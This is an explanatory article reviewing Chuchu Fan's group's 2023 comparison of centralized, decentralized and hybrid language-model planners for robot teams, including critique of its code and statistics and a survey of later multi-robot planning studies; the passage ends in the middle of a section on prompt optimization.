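# Chuchu Fan on language models planning for robot teams: centralized and decentralized systems compared

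## How can language models plan for a team of robots, and which four ways did the study compare?

Chuchu Fan is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she leads the Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab (REALM). According to her department, the group uses rigorous mathematics, including formal methods, machine learning and control theory, to design, analyze and verify safe autonomous systems.

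A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on text, that continues whatever prompt it receives. Given a description of a scene and a goal, it can write out the actions a robot should take. For a team of robots, one model could plan for all of them, each robot could have its own model, or a designer could mix the two arrangements. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2023), by Yongchao Chen, Jacob Arkin, Yang Zhang, Nicholas Roy and Chuchu Fan, compared four such systems in simulated warehouse tasks. The system that succeeded most often was a mixture in which a central model plans and one model per robot checks the plan.

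In these systems, the language models do task planning, which means choosing each robot's next high-level action, such as moving one box or lifting another. Other software computes the exact motion of each arm. Earlier planning methods for robot teams usually need careful tuning for a specific scenario, whereas a pretrained model can start on a new task from a new description. The researchers wanted to keep this generality.

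Language models process text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and users pay by the token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The study used mid-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with windows of 8,192 and 4,097 tokens for prompt and answer together.

### Why a team is harder than one robot

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can choose among four actions, a team of four has 4⁴ = 256 joint actions and a team of 32 has 4³², about 18 billion billion. Many of these are useless, and some end in a crash because a robot's safe actions depend on what its neighbor does in the same step.

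Prompts also grow when the models exchange messages, because each model has to process the messages already written. If every message takes 50 tokens and each robot's model writes once, the models for N robots together process 50 × N(N−1)/2 tokens of earlier messages. That is 300 tokens for four robots and 24,800 for 32, or about 83 times as many tokens for a team eight times the size, not counting the description of the scene. Chen and colleagues add that long prompts can dilute the information that matters for the current decision.

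The study started from two 2023 systems. In *RoCo*, Mandi, Jain and Song (2023) assigned an LLM to each robot arm and had the models hold a dialogue before every action. Each message ends by either passing the discussion on or proposing a final plan for everyone, and a model can propose a final plan only after every model has contributed at least once. In *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) built CoELA, in which two simulated household agents each see only part of the scene. Messages take time, so a CoELA agent first drafts the best message it could send and then decides whether sending it is worth more than acting.

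It was unclear whether dialogue helps even in small teams. Mandi and colleagues compared dialogue with a single central planner that received the full scene, with 20 runs per task. The central planner did better on four of six tabletop tasks, including packing groceries (82 percent success against 44) and sweeping the floor, where the difference was a single run. Dialogue did better on sorting cubes (93 percent against 70) and moving a rope. These experiments involved two or three robots, and Chen and colleagues wanted to know what happens with many more.

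### One planning step

All four systems use the same loop to plan one step at a time. Hand-written functions first turn the scene into text, giving the locations of the boxes, targets and robots and the actions available to each robot. Every model receives the whole scene and the capabilities of every robot, so "decentralized" here refers only to who makes the decisions. Planning for robots with only a partial view is a different problem.

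The model or models then produce a joint plan, with one action for each robot that will move. A rule-based program checks that the plan has the right format and uses only available actions. If it finds an error, it sends back a description of the error and prompts for a new plan. Once the plan passes, the simulated robots carry it out, and the resulting state goes into the prompts for the next step. Chen (2024), in *multi-agent-framework*, released the code and many of the prompts, which include details that the paper doesn't specify. In that code, six failed checks in a row end the trial, and a team has between 20 and 40 planning steps to finish, depending on the task and its size.

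The checker does not rule out collisions, so the list of available actions includes moves that would cause them, and the planner has to avoid those moves. In one task's code, the checking routine computes whether two robots would end up in the same place but ignores the result. The program uses that test only during execution, when a collision ends the trial. RoCo's checks did cover collisions, and its models received the reason for a rejected plan. A few lines of ordinary code could have done the same here. The study's success rates therefore partly measure how well language models detect collisions unaided under each arrangement.

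### The four systems

A small example shows how the systems differ. Two robot arms stand in neighboring cells of a grid. The cells share an upper and a lower corner, and each corner can hold one box. The left arm must pass a blue box to the right, the right arm must pass a red box to the left, and both are about to use the upper corner. The trial fails if both boxes land there, but both moves succeed if the right arm uses the lower corner instead.

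In the centralized system, CMAS, a single LLM takes the scene as input and outputs both arms' actions in one response. There is no dialogue, and each step takes one model call unless the check finds an error. If the plan accounts for the conflict, it sends the red box to the lower corner. If not, the plan still passes the check because its format is correct and both moves are on the list, and the boxes collide.

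In the decentralized system, DMAS, each arm has its own LLM, and the models write in turn. The left arm's model might propose the upper corner for the blue box and end its message with the word PROCEED, which hands the turn to the next model. The right arm's model reads that message along with the scene and can then propose the lower corner for the red box. Each later message is added to the next model's prompt. The dialogue ends when one model writes EXECUTE followed by an action for every robot that is to move. The prompt tells the models to do this only after everyone has made a proposal and had it approved, but Chen's code only searches for the word, so a model that writes it too early can end the discussion. The code allows four rounds, and the authors count a team as failed if it reaches no consensus within the limit.

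HMAS-1 is a hybrid that adds a central planner before the same discussion. The central LLM writes a first plan, perhaps with both boxes bound for the upper corner. The arms' models then discuss this plan as in DMAS until one of them writes EXECUTE. The right arm's model may spot the problem and propose the lower corner, and either model can then end the dialogue with the corrected plan. The central model plays no further part in that step. Only robots with an action in the first plan take part, which shortens the dialogue.

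HMAS-2 starts the same way but keeps the central model in charge. Each arm with an action in the plan sends the plan to its own LLM, which either answers "I Agree" or briefly explains an objection. These answers go to the central model, and in the released code the arms' models do not see one another's replies. If the right arm's model objects that two boxes are heading for the same corner, the central model gets the objection along with its earlier plan and writes a new plan. The new plan might overcorrect, for example by moving both boxes to the lower corner after both arms' models have objected, and a second round of feedback could catch that.

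Chen and colleagues say that this exchange in HMAS-2 continues until every robot's model agrees. However, their code allows only one round of feedback in the simplest task and up to three in the others, after which the latest plan goes ahead even if some models still object. The central model is also allowed to repeat its old plan if it finds no error in it.

### Prompts and history

The prompts in all four systems have the same structure. They start with the task and its constraints, followed by the history of earlier steps, the current state of the boxes, and each robot's position and available actions. The next part depends on the model's role. A robot's model gets its own state and the others' messages or plan, while the central model in HMAS-2 gets the robots' feedback. The prompt ends with instructions on how to respond and in what format, plus an explanation of the error if the checker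 has just rejected a plan.

History is the part of the prompt that can grow without limit. The authors tested three versions of it with HMAS-2: no history, a state-action history that records past scene states and the actions taken in them, and a full history that also includes the dialogue. They used the state-action history everywhere else because it gave the best balance between task success and token use.

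A sliding window trims the history of earlier steps to keep the prompt within 3,500 tokens, which leaves about 600 tokens for the answer with GPT-3.5. The program adds the most recent step first, then older ones for as long as they fit, and drops the rest. It doesn't trim the discussion in the current step, so a long discussion leaves less room for the history and can still push the prompt over the model's limit. DMAS is most at risk because every decision it makes depends on dialogue.

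### The four test tasks

The authors designed four tasks in two dimensions, each with a goal of finishing in as few steps as possible.

| Task | Robots | What a robot can do in one step | What counts as a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 4, 8, 16 or 32 fixed arms | Move a box from its cell to a neighboring cell; move a box to its target in the same cell; do nothing | None possible |
| BoxNet2 | 4, 8, 16 or 32 fixed arms | Move a box from one corner of its cell to another; move a box from a corner to its target in the cell; do nothing | Two boxes on one corner |
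| Warehouse | 4, 6, 8 or 10 mobile robots | Move one place left or right; pick up an adjacent box; put a box in the target region; leave the target region; do nothing | Two robots in one place |
| BoxLift | 4, 6, 8 or 10 lifting robots | Lift a box, alone or with others | None possible |

Each system ran ten trials at each team size, with varied starting conditions, for a total of 40 trials per task. A trial fails if there is a collision, if the models do not agree in time, if the plan keeps failing the check, if the text exceeds the context window, or if the team runs out of steps.

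In both BoxNet tasks each arm stays in its own cell, so a box with a distant target has to pass from arm to arm. BoxNet2 is harder because every handover uses a corner with room for only one box. Chen's code places at most five boxes in BoxNet2, one per color, whether there are four arms or 32, and between five and 15 in BoxNet1. Most arms in the largest grids therefore have nothing to move in a given step. The hybrid systems consult only the arms that have an action, but DMAS has no such limit, so part of its difficulty with large teams comes from letting idle arms join the dialogue.

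In Warehouse, the robots drive along fixed paths between permitted locations, fetch boxes and carry them to a target region. A robot can pick up a box only from a location directly beside it. The code checks for collisions after all robots have moved, so two robots that swap places in a single step do not count as colliding.

BoxLift has no collisions, but the models receive only the size of each box, not its weight. The robots differ in strength, and several can lift a box together if their combined capacity is enough for its weight. In the released code, a box's weight follows its volume with random variation of about 10 percent, and one box in 20 is also 50 percent heavier or lighter than expected. A box of volume 6 usually weighs about 6 units, but occasionally it weighs about 9. The models get information about the weight only from feedback after a failed lift, so a planner that keeps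 no record of past steps can send the same robots to the same box again.

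## Which system succeeded most often, and what did it cost in tokens?

HMAS-2, in which one model per robot checks a central model's plan, had the highest success rate in all four tasks. With GPT-4 it completed 121 of its 160 trials, or 76 percent. CMAS, the central planner on its own, completed 83 trials, HMAS-1 completed 53, and the fully decentralized DMAS completed 31. HMAS-2 used roughly 2 to 22 times as many tokens as CMAS, depending on the task.

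Chen and colleagues ran all four systems with gpt-4-0613, then ran CMAS and HMAS-2 again with gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. Each task had 40 trials, so one trial changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

| Task | DMAS | HMAS-1 | CMAS | HMAS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 25% | 52.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| BoxNet2 | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Warehouse | 0% | 5% | 15% | 62.5% |
| BoxLift | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 100% |

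The four systems ranked in the same order by success rate in every task. CMAS and HMAS-1 both begin with a plan from a central model, but HMAS-1 has the robots' models discuss the plan before carrying it out, and its success rate is 10 to 22.5 percentage points lower. Adding more models therefore did not help by itself. It did help in HMAS-2, where the robots' models could object to the plan but the central model still wrote it.

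HMAS-2's lead over CMAS was largest in the environments where robots can collide. HMAS-2 had 12 more successes in BoxNet2 and 19 more in Warehouse, but only three more in BoxNet1 and four more in BoxLift.

### Larger teams

With few robots, CMAS did about as well as HMAS-2 in most tasks, but its success rate fell much faster as the team grew. The exception was Warehouse, where CMAS did worse at every team size. Chen and colleagues conclude that a single central model tends to produce unreasonable plans in more complex tasks.

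Each point on these curves comes from ten trials, so one trial moves it by ten percentage points. The tasks also change in other ways as robots are added. In the BoxNet tasks, the grid grows with the team while the number of boxes stays about the same, so boxes have farther to travel and the description of the scene gets longer. In BoxLift, Chen's code generates 10 boxes for four robots and 24 for ten robots. The curves therefore show how the systems perform on larger problems, where coordinating more robots is only part of the added difficulty.

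### Why the systems differ

Chen and colleagues observed that the models in DMAS often exchanged messages for many rounds before acting. The models repeated earlier messages or kept proposing the same action, which filled the prompt and diluted the information that mattered. Chen and colleagues suggest that the central model's first plan in HMAS-1 gives the discussion a better starting point, which would explain why HMAS-1 did better than DMAS. But a robot's model could still get stuck on its own proposed action, as one of the paper's sample dialogues shows.

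The authors attribute HMAS-2's results to error correction. In another sample dialogue, the robots' models detect that a plan would cause a collision and send that feedback to the central model, which then changes the plan. This explanation fits the results, since HMAS-2 gained most in the two tasks with collisions. The authors support it with examples but do not count how many failures of each kind the feedback prevented.

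A single extra model reviewing the whole plan might have brought some of the same benefit, since every model in the study sees the full scene. Chen and colleagues did not test this simpler design, so their results show that a review step helps, but not that each robot needs its own reviewer.

### Token use

The table below compares token use in successful runs. The first two columns use the paper's relative scale, where lower is better, and the last column divides HMAS-2's figure by CMAS's.

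| Task | CMAS | HMAS-2 | HMAS-2 ÷ CMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 4.09 | 9.00 | 2.2 |
| BoxNet2 | 1.00 | 5.22 | 5.2 |
| Warehouse | 1.00 | 9.21 | 9.2 |
| BoxLift | 1.00 | 21.52 | 21.5 |

The number of model calls explains much of this. CMAS calls the model once per step unless it has to correct an error. If ten robots all have an action in HMAS-2, the system calls the central model once, calls each robot's model once, and calls the central model again if any reply contains an objection. With the three rounds of feedback that the code allows in BoxLift, one step can take 1 + 3 × 11 = 34 calls. BoxNet1 allows only one round and usually has few active arms, which helps explain its much smaller ratio. No robot's model receives the others' replies, so their calls could run in parallel, which would save time but not tokens.

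According to the paper, DMAS used more calls and tokens than any other system. This comparison covers only BoxNet1 and BoxLift, because the token figures exclude failed runs and DMAS never succeeded in the other two tasks. Excluding failures also affects the comparison between CMAS and HMAS-2. In Warehouse, CMAS succeeded six times and HMAS-2 succeeded 25 times, and the extra successes probably include harder scenes that take more steps.

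The scale itself has an oddity. By the authors' formula, each system's average is divided by the smallest average in the comparison:

relative tokens = a system's average tokens ÷ the lowest average among the systems

The system that uses the fewest tokens or steps should therefore score exactly 1.00, but no system does for tokens in BoxNet1 or for steps in any task.

The reason may lie in Chen's analysis script, which divides the tokens used in each successful run by the fewest used in any successful run of the same trial, then averages the ratios. A system therefore scores 1.00 only if it used the fewest tokens in every trial it completed. The script also includes a version of CMAS without history, which the published table omits. That version has shorter prompts and probably used the fewest tokens in BoxNet1.

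The released script is set to BoxNet2 and averages only four trials per team size, so it cannot be the exact script that produced the published table. If the table's ratios were averaged the same way, those in the last column are approximate, because wherever CMAS failed, the script would have compared HMAS-2 with some other successful run, possibly HMAS-2's own.

### What the history contributes

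When Chen and colleagues varied the history in HMAS-2, the state-action history worked best. Adding the past dialogue made results slightly worse, which they attribute to dilution by long prompts. The limit on prompt length could also explain the drop, because fewer past steps fit when each includes its dialogue.

Removing the history lowered success much more, from 100 percent to zero in BoxLift. Failed lifts are the models' only source of information about a box's weight, and Chen's code stores that feedback only in the history.

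Suppose a box has a volume of 6 and weighs 6.5, and the central model sends two robots with a combined capacity of 6 to lift it. The lift fails. Without a history, the next prompt describes the same box and robots but doesn't mention the failure. The code also sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. The model will therefore tend to write the same plan again until the team runs out of steps. Each trial has many boxes, so at least one is likely to cause this problem.

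### A weaker model and a 3D test

Both CMAS and HMAS-2 did much worse with GPT-3.5, which the results table labels "GPT-3". The authors take this as a reminder that such planners depend on the underlying model's quality. A checking step cannot make up for a model that often misses errors in a plan.

The 3D test put three or six robot arms in PyBullet, a physics simulator. The arms had to place each box in a bowl of the same color, and each arm could reach only its own area and the border with its neighbors. An image-recognition model called ViLD located and described the objects. If an arm dropped a box, the system had to plan again from the new scene.

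CMAS and HMAS-2 both succeeded in all ten runs at each team size. With three arms, HMAS-2 used 3.28 times as many tokens as CMAS. With six arms, the gap nearly closed, and the token figures were 1.31 for HMAS-2 and 1.18 for CMAS. CMAS needed about 35 percent more steps with six arms, which offset much of its advantage in tokens. HMAS-2 made 2.65 times as many calls, so its average call must have been much shorter.

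This test shows that the planning loop can work with imperfect vision and dropped boxes. It gives little evidence of which system is more reliable, because neither failed. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 percent. Collisions were unlikely because the arms could place boxes anywhere within reach along a border. The test therefore largely left out the problem on which HMAS-2 had its biggest advantage.

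### How strong is the evidence?

With forty trials, each success rate is quite uncertain. A 95 percent Wilson interval gives a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed number of successes.

| Task | CMAS: successes in 40 | CMAS: 95% interval | HMAS-2: successes in 40 | HMAS-2: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 30 | 60–86% | 33 | 68–91% |
| BoxNet2 | 11 | 16–43% | 23 | 42–71% |
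| Warehouse | 6 | 7–29% | 25 | 47–76% |
| BoxLift | 36 | 77–96% | 40 | 91–100% |

The Warehouse intervals are far apart, and those for BoxNet2 barely touch. In BoxNet1 they overlap widely, and a difference of three trials could easily be due to chance.

Chen's code runs every system on the same saved scenes, so the systems can be compared more directly. In BoxLift, HMAS-2 succeeded on every scene and CMAS failed on four. If the two were equally good, all four differences would favor the same system one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a real advantage. In Warehouse, the least favorable split for HMAS-2 is 25 scenes that only it completed and six that only CMAS completed. If the systems were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

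The released code raises further doubts about the two tasks without collisions. In BoxLift, the prompts for the robots' models include the true weight of each box, while the central model is given only the volumes. If the published runs used these prompts, HMAS-2 had information that CMAS lacked. The result without history is some evidence that the runs did not use them, since models given the weights should have been able to correct at least a few plans.

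The BoxLift code also doesn't enforce the rule that each robot can lift only one box per step, so a plan that sends the same robot to two boxes at once can still succeed. This applies to every system and may have raised all the BoxLift scores.

In BoxNet1, the released code gives the central model in CMAS no history, even when history is enabled in the settings, whereas HMAS-2 receives it. That would put CMAS at a disadvantage. Again, the published runs may have differed from the released code, because without a history CMAS should have used close to the fewest tokens, yet its token score was 4.09.

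The DMAS results for Warehouse and BoxLift are harder to check because the released code for both uses an undefined variable and so cannot run as published.

The case for HMAS-2 over CMAS therefore rests mainly on Warehouse and BoxNet2, where the differences are large. Those are also the tasks where a simple collision check might have changed the result.

### Tokens per success

A system that uses few tokens but often fails may have to run many times before it succeeds. Dividing the tokens per run by the success rate gives the expected cost of one success. As an illustration, assume that failed runs cost as much as successful ones and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. In Warehouse, the cost is then:

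- **CMAS:** 1.00 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7
- **HMAS-2:** 9.21 ÷ 0.625 = 14.7

On these assumptions, CMAS uses less than half as many tokens per completed task, even though it fails 85 percent of the time. By the same calculation, it also uses fewer tokens per success in the other three tasks. The true figures could be higher or lower, because a failed run may end early in a collision or continue to the step limit.

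Retrying helps only if the planner can produce a different plan. At a temperature of zero, the model will tend to repeat its plan for the same scene, so a designer would have to add some randomness or describe the failure in the prompt. Even then, some scenes may be too hard for CMAS on any attempt.

CMAS is therefore the better choice for saving tokens when a failure does no harm and the team can start again, as in a simulation. A real collision can damage robots or injure people, and saving tokens doesn't make up for that. A warehouse operator could get some of the benefit of low-token retries by simulating each step first and sending the robots only the plans that pass. CMAS with this check could compete with HMAS-2, but the study did not test it.

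## Does the answer hold for other robots, other settings and newer models?

Chen and colleagues give every language model the same full information. They also assume that messages always arrive and use nothing except tokens, and that the robots all move at once. These assumptions remove the usual reasons for decentralizing. Engineers give robots their own planners when each robot sees something the others can't, when communication is slow or unreliable, or when the team must keep working after one computer fails.

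DMAS therefore divides the discussion among the robots' models but gives them all the same information. One robot's model can point out a conflict or propose a better move, but it can't add any facts about the scene that the other models' prompts lack. The discussion can only add reasoning, which a single model with the same prompt could do alone. The poor results of DMAS are evidence against turn-by-turn discussion when every model's prompt already contains all the facts.

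Later papers often cite the result without this condition. *IMR-LLM* (2026), on planning for industrial robots, treats the study as proof that a single central model succeeds more often and uses fewer tokens. *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) says centralized communication has the same two advantages, provided the planner gets proper feedback. Both summaries fit the comparison with DMAS, but the study contains no evidence about robots that see different things.

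### Was the context window the problem?

DMAS had to fit its discussions into 8,192 tokens, whereas leading models now accept hundreds of thousands. Chen and colleagues list five ways a trial can fail but don't report how many trials failed in each way, so it is unknown how many failures a larger context window would have prevented.

The context window probably hurt the largest teams, but it is an unlikely explanation for the failures of the smallest. Four rounds of discussion produce up to 16 messages for four robots and 128 for 32 robots. As a rough estimate, suppose each message takes 50 tokens and the rest of the prompt takes 3,500. The discussion among 32 robots then adds 6,400 tokens and overflows the window, while the discussion among four adds only 800. Four robots would need messages of almost 300 tokens each to fill the window, yet DMAS failed every trial in BoxNet2 and Warehouse,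 including those with four robots.

Repetitive dialogue is a separate problem, and it has persisted with larger context windows. In *DynaHMRC*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) saw it in a decentralized system built on GPT-4o, which has a 128,000-token window. Most of their calls used fewer than 4,000 tokens on average, including both prompt and answer. The robots still sent identical messages several times and kept reminding teammates of work already done.

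Long prompts can also worsen a central planner's performance. If each robot sees only its surroundings, the central planner has the longest prompt, because it has to include every robot's reports.

### A decentralized team that beat a central planner

DynaHMRC is the strongest result against central planning. It coordinates two to four household robots of different types: a fixed arm, an arm on a mobile base, a wheeled robot that can only explore, and a drone. In simulation, they pack objects into a tray, sort colored solids and stack sandwiches. Each robot has a map of the furniture but must find the objects, and it knows only what it has observed or heard from teammates. The system works in four stages:

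1. Each robot's model describes its robot's abilities to the others.
2. Each model proposes a division of labor and writes a short speech on why its robot should lead.
3. The models vote. If three rounds produce no clear winner, another model chooses. About 80 percent of elections end in the first round.
4. The leader's proposal becomes the shared plan, but each robot's model chooses its own next action. At fixed intervals every model reports on progress, and the leader revises the plan.

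Yu and colleagues compared this system with COHERENT, in which one central model receives all the robots' observations and the full history, then chooses every robot's action at every step. Both systems used GPT-4o. Some tests changed the task partway through. The success rates and step counts below are simple averages over the team compositions in each setting. Token counts are in thousands per run.

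| Setting | Success: COHERENT | Success: DynaHMRC | Steps: COHERENT | Steps: DynaHMRC | Tokens: COHERENT | Tokens: DynaHMRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58% | 82% | 18.5 | 18.6 | 117 | 206 |
| Goal changes | 51% | 83% | 21.5 | 18.2 | 125 | 211 |
| Area closes to a robot | 68% | 85% | 17.2 | 20.0 | 135 | 241 |
| Robot joins | 64% | 77% | 18.2 | 20.6 | 136 | 280 |
| Robot leaves | 56% | 60% | 19.2 | 19.5 | 129 | 216 |

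All of these tasks were of medium difficulty. The first row covers 162 runs per system, although many repeat the same set of objects. DynaHMRC succeeded more often in every setting but did not consistently take fewer steps. COHERENT's robots spent much of their time waiting. In four-robot teams with no change to the task, they took an average of 6.6 actions other than waiting, compared with 15.5 for DynaHMRC's.

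On unchanged tasks, DynaHMRC made about 67 model calls per run and COHERENT made about 18. COHERENT's calls were longer, at roughly 6,700 tokens each, but DynaHMRC still used about 1.8 times as many tokens per run. Assuming that the token averages include failed runs, the gap is smaller per completed task, with DynaHMRC using about 250,000 tokens and COHERENT about 203,000. When the goal changed, these figures were almost equal, at 252,000 and 246,000.

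Yu and colleagues illustrate COHERENT's weakness with one failed run. A fixed arm, a mobile arm and a drone had to put a book, a fork and a bar of soap in a tray. By step 9, the central model had counted a tube of toothpaste, which was not on the list, as progress. Once the soap was in the tray too, the model treated the job as nearly or fully complete, and it repeatedly issued instructions to wait from step 19 to step 26. At step 27 it instructed the fixed arm to pick up the fork, which was outside that arm's view. The run ended at step 30 with the fork still missing from the tray.

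One wrong estimate had left the whole team idle. A few lines of code comparing the tray with the list of targets would have caught this particular error. Decentralized robots also sometimes wait needlessly. In DynaHMRC, some stuck so rigidly to their assigned roles that they waited while a teammate searched alone.

### What the comparison leaves open

COHERENT has to piece the scene together from several robots' reports, which CMAS did not have to do in the warehouse tasks. It also lacks HMAS-2's model on each robot, which checks an order before the robot carries it out. Such a check might have revealed earlier that the fixed arm could not see the fork. Yu and colleagues did not test a central planner with this kind of feedback.

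DynaHMRC is also partly centralized, because one elected leader maintains the shared plan. A second version of the system uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model that the authors trained on 30,390 examples from these tasks. Removing the leader from that version lowered success by 4 to 20 percentage points, depending on the setting. Replacing half the votes for leader with random ones had less effect, barely changing success in the packing task.

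However, the earlier decentralized system, CoELA, has no leader and still did better than COHERENT after all four kinds of change. When the goal changed, for example, CoELA succeeded in 78 percent of runs, compared with 51 percent for COHERENT. Much of DynaHMRC's advantage may therefore come from letting each robot plan from its own observations, unless COHERENT is a weak example of central planning.

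The tests provide little evidence of how well the systems survive a breakdown. DynaHMRC's advantage shrank to four percentage points when a robot left without warning. No test switched off COHERENT's central model. DynaHMRC holds no second election, so a team that lost its leader would also lose the only model that revises the shared plan.

### Central planners that cope with partial views

A central planner does not need to observe everything itself if the robots report what they find. *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (2025) describes one that receives each robot's learned estimates of which objects are likely to be in which rooms.

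*ELHPlan* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a central planner on two simulated household benchmarks in which the agents start with no knowledge of the scene. The agents' observations go into a shared memory. The central model then writes several actions at a time for each agent, along with the subgoal they serve. On a transport benchmark with two agents and GPT-4o, ELHPlan delivered 79 percent of the objects and used about 33,000 tokens per task, while CoELA delivered 72 percent and used about 76,000.

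On the second benchmark, which consists of household chores, a stronger decentralized system called REVECA did better than ELHPlan, needing 49.7 steps rather than 54.1, again with GPT-4o. But REVECA used 72,500 tokens per task, more than three times ELHPlan's 22,200.

Centralization is probably not the main source of this saving. When Ling and colleagues made ELHPlan plan one action at a time, the number of steps rose by 63 percent and the computing time more than doubled. A decentralized system could also plan several actions ahead. The saving also depends on team size. With five agents, ELHPlan used about 146,000 tokens, against more than 237,000 for CoELA. ELHPlan used more than six times as many tokens with five agents as with two, although Ling and colleagues describe its resource use as nearly constant.

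*MiTa* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines local proposals with a central decision. Each agent's model proposes its next action, then a manager model assigns actions to all the agents. This reverses the order in HMAS-2. On the same household chores, three agents finished in an average of 34.4 steps with MiTa and 39.3 with CoELA. The difference was smaller with two agents, which averaged 48.8 steps with MiTa and 51.3 with CoELA.

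Taking away the manager's power to assign actions raised MiTa's average with three agents from 34.4 steps to 48.4, well above CoELA's. The manager helped much less when the agents had to rely on camera images instead of exact descriptions of objects, since a manager can do little to coordinate agents with poor information. In that case, the same change raised the average only from 68.2 steps to 72.9.

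The design of the central planner also matters. Gupta, Asbery and colleagues (2025) argue in *RobotFleet* that central planning can improve plans by using knowledge of the whole fleet, though they note concerns about scale and communication failures. In their system, a language model splits goals into subtasks and records which must come first. Either a language model or an optimization program then assigns the subtasks to robots.

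In a simulation with five robots and ten goals, the robots were idle 43 percent of the time when the model planned each goal separately and the program assigned the work. Idle time rose to 90 percent when one prompt covered every goal and a language model made the assignments. Gupta and colleagues did not test a decentralized system, and they assumed that every task succeeds in a fixed time.

The system also ran on two real robots. A wheeled robot reported finding a cup in the living room, and the central planner then sent a robot with an arm to fetch it. People controlled the arm remotely while it handled objects, so the test demonstrates replanning from a local report but not autonomous manipulation.

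### What newer models might change

No published study appears to have run the four original systems, or their warehouse tasks, on the leading models of late 2026. The newer robot studies mostly use GPT-4o and other models from 2024 and 2025.

In those studies, the choice of model can matter more than the arrangement. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in DynaHMRC with other general models, success rates on unchanged tasks ranged from 37 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 76 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That range is wider than the gap between DynaHMRC and COHERENT. Their small model with extra training reached 85 percent, so familiarity with the task can matter more than model size.

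Which agent gets the strong model also matters. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) argues that the quality of centralized coordination depends entirely on the central model. MiTa's results partly support this. Giving the ordinary members the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the average step count by about one, but giving it to the manager raised it by 6.5. A designer with a limited budget could therefore use one strong central model and cheaper models on the robots.

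The broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), comes from outside robotics. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement across six benchmarks and three families of models. The arrangements include a single agent and centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams. Systems without central verification tended to spread errors more, which fits HMAS-2's advantage over DMAS. Coordination also helped less once a single agent performed well enough alone.

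If the second pattern holds for robots, stronger models will reduce the benefit of HMAS-2's extra checks. So far, though, the benefit has grown in one task, Warehouse, where HMAS-2 led CMAS by 10 percentage points with GPT-3.5 and by 47.5 with GPT-4. Both results make sense if checking helps only when the checker is good enough to find errors and the planner still makes them. If a current model reliably avoided collisions alone, the robots' models would have little to correct.

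### Which conditions favor which arrangement?

A central model looks best for small teams with shared information and simple tasks. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) compares central and decentralized planning for two agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. Central planning needed less computation because one model could consider both agents at once, while the decentralized version needed more communication and replanning. The gap narrowed as the tasks became more complex.

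When robots compete for the same space or objects, the evidence favors central planning with a check. HMAS-2 had its largest leads in the two warehouse tasks with collisions. Even DynaHMRC's results suggest that central planning avoids conflicts better in larger teams. With four robots and no change to the task, DynaHMRC averaged 1.4 conflicting actions per run, compared with 1.0 for COHERENT, although DynaHMRC completed more tasks.

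The evidence for local planning is strongest in tasks where robots must search and the goal may change. When the goal changed at the third step of DynaHMRC's packing task, DynaHMRC had a success rate of 50 percent, compared with 15 percent for COHERENT using the same model. If tokens are scarce, ELHPlan's results support using a central planner that writes several actions per call, although it takes slightly more steps than the best decentralized system.

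Models that run on board the robots should have an advantage when communication is unreliable, but there is little evidence for this. DynaHMRC's small model ran on a robot's own computer and took about 12 seconds per decision. It succeeded in all eight trials with three real robots, while the GPT-4o version succeeded in five. But the robots still needed an outside connection because they relied on GPT-4o to interpret camera images and judge whether actions had worked.

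Neither centralized nor decentralized planning has been properly tested on large teams whose robots see only part of the scene. DynaHMRC's teams had at most four robots and ELHPlan's at most five agents, while the trials with 32 robots gave every model the full scene.

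## What did Fan's group do next to make such planning reliable?

Fan says she aims to prove that autonomous systems are safe. "At REALM, we give every machine learning algorithm a proof," she says in MIT's *Designing Safe and Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2023), a profile from a few months before the comparison of robot teams. She says learned systems fail because they have a limited ability to handle new data and lack formal guarantees.

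In the same profile, Fan argues for decentralized control of large fleets, based on a method that covers more than 1,000 aerial vehicles. This does not conflict with the success of HMAS-2's central planner, because Fan was describing the controllers that keep vehicles from colliding, not task assignment.

None of the four systems guarantees a correct plan, since even HMAS-2's checks can miss an error. In later papers, the group relies less on dialogue between models. Instead, it improves the prompt automatically, leaves safety to a separate controller, or has the model write a program that finds the plan.

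### Better prompts

The researchers wrote the prompts for all four systems by hand. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2024), in *PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)*, automated the search for better ones. The search repeats four steps:

1. A model attempts the task from several starting conditions, using a candidate prompt, until it finishes or makes an error.
2. Rules written by people turn each error into a short report, for example that an action caused a collision or that the model keeps repeating an answer that achieves nothing.
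3. A model summarizes ten randomly chosen reports and uses the summary to write new prompts.
4. The five best prompts become the starting points for the next round. The search ends after three rounds without improvement.

Testing a prompt takes many model calls, so from the fourth round a small model predicts which candidates are worth testing. The search still has to try about 100 prompts. The rules take little work, since each task needs only two to four new error types and their exact wording has little effect.

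The scores below are the share of sub-goals reached. This measure is more lenient than the success rate, because a team that delivers half its boxes still scores 0.5.

| Task | GPT-3.5, hand-written prompt | GPT-3.5, optimized prompt | GPT-4, hand-written prompt | GPT-4, optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| BoxNet2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
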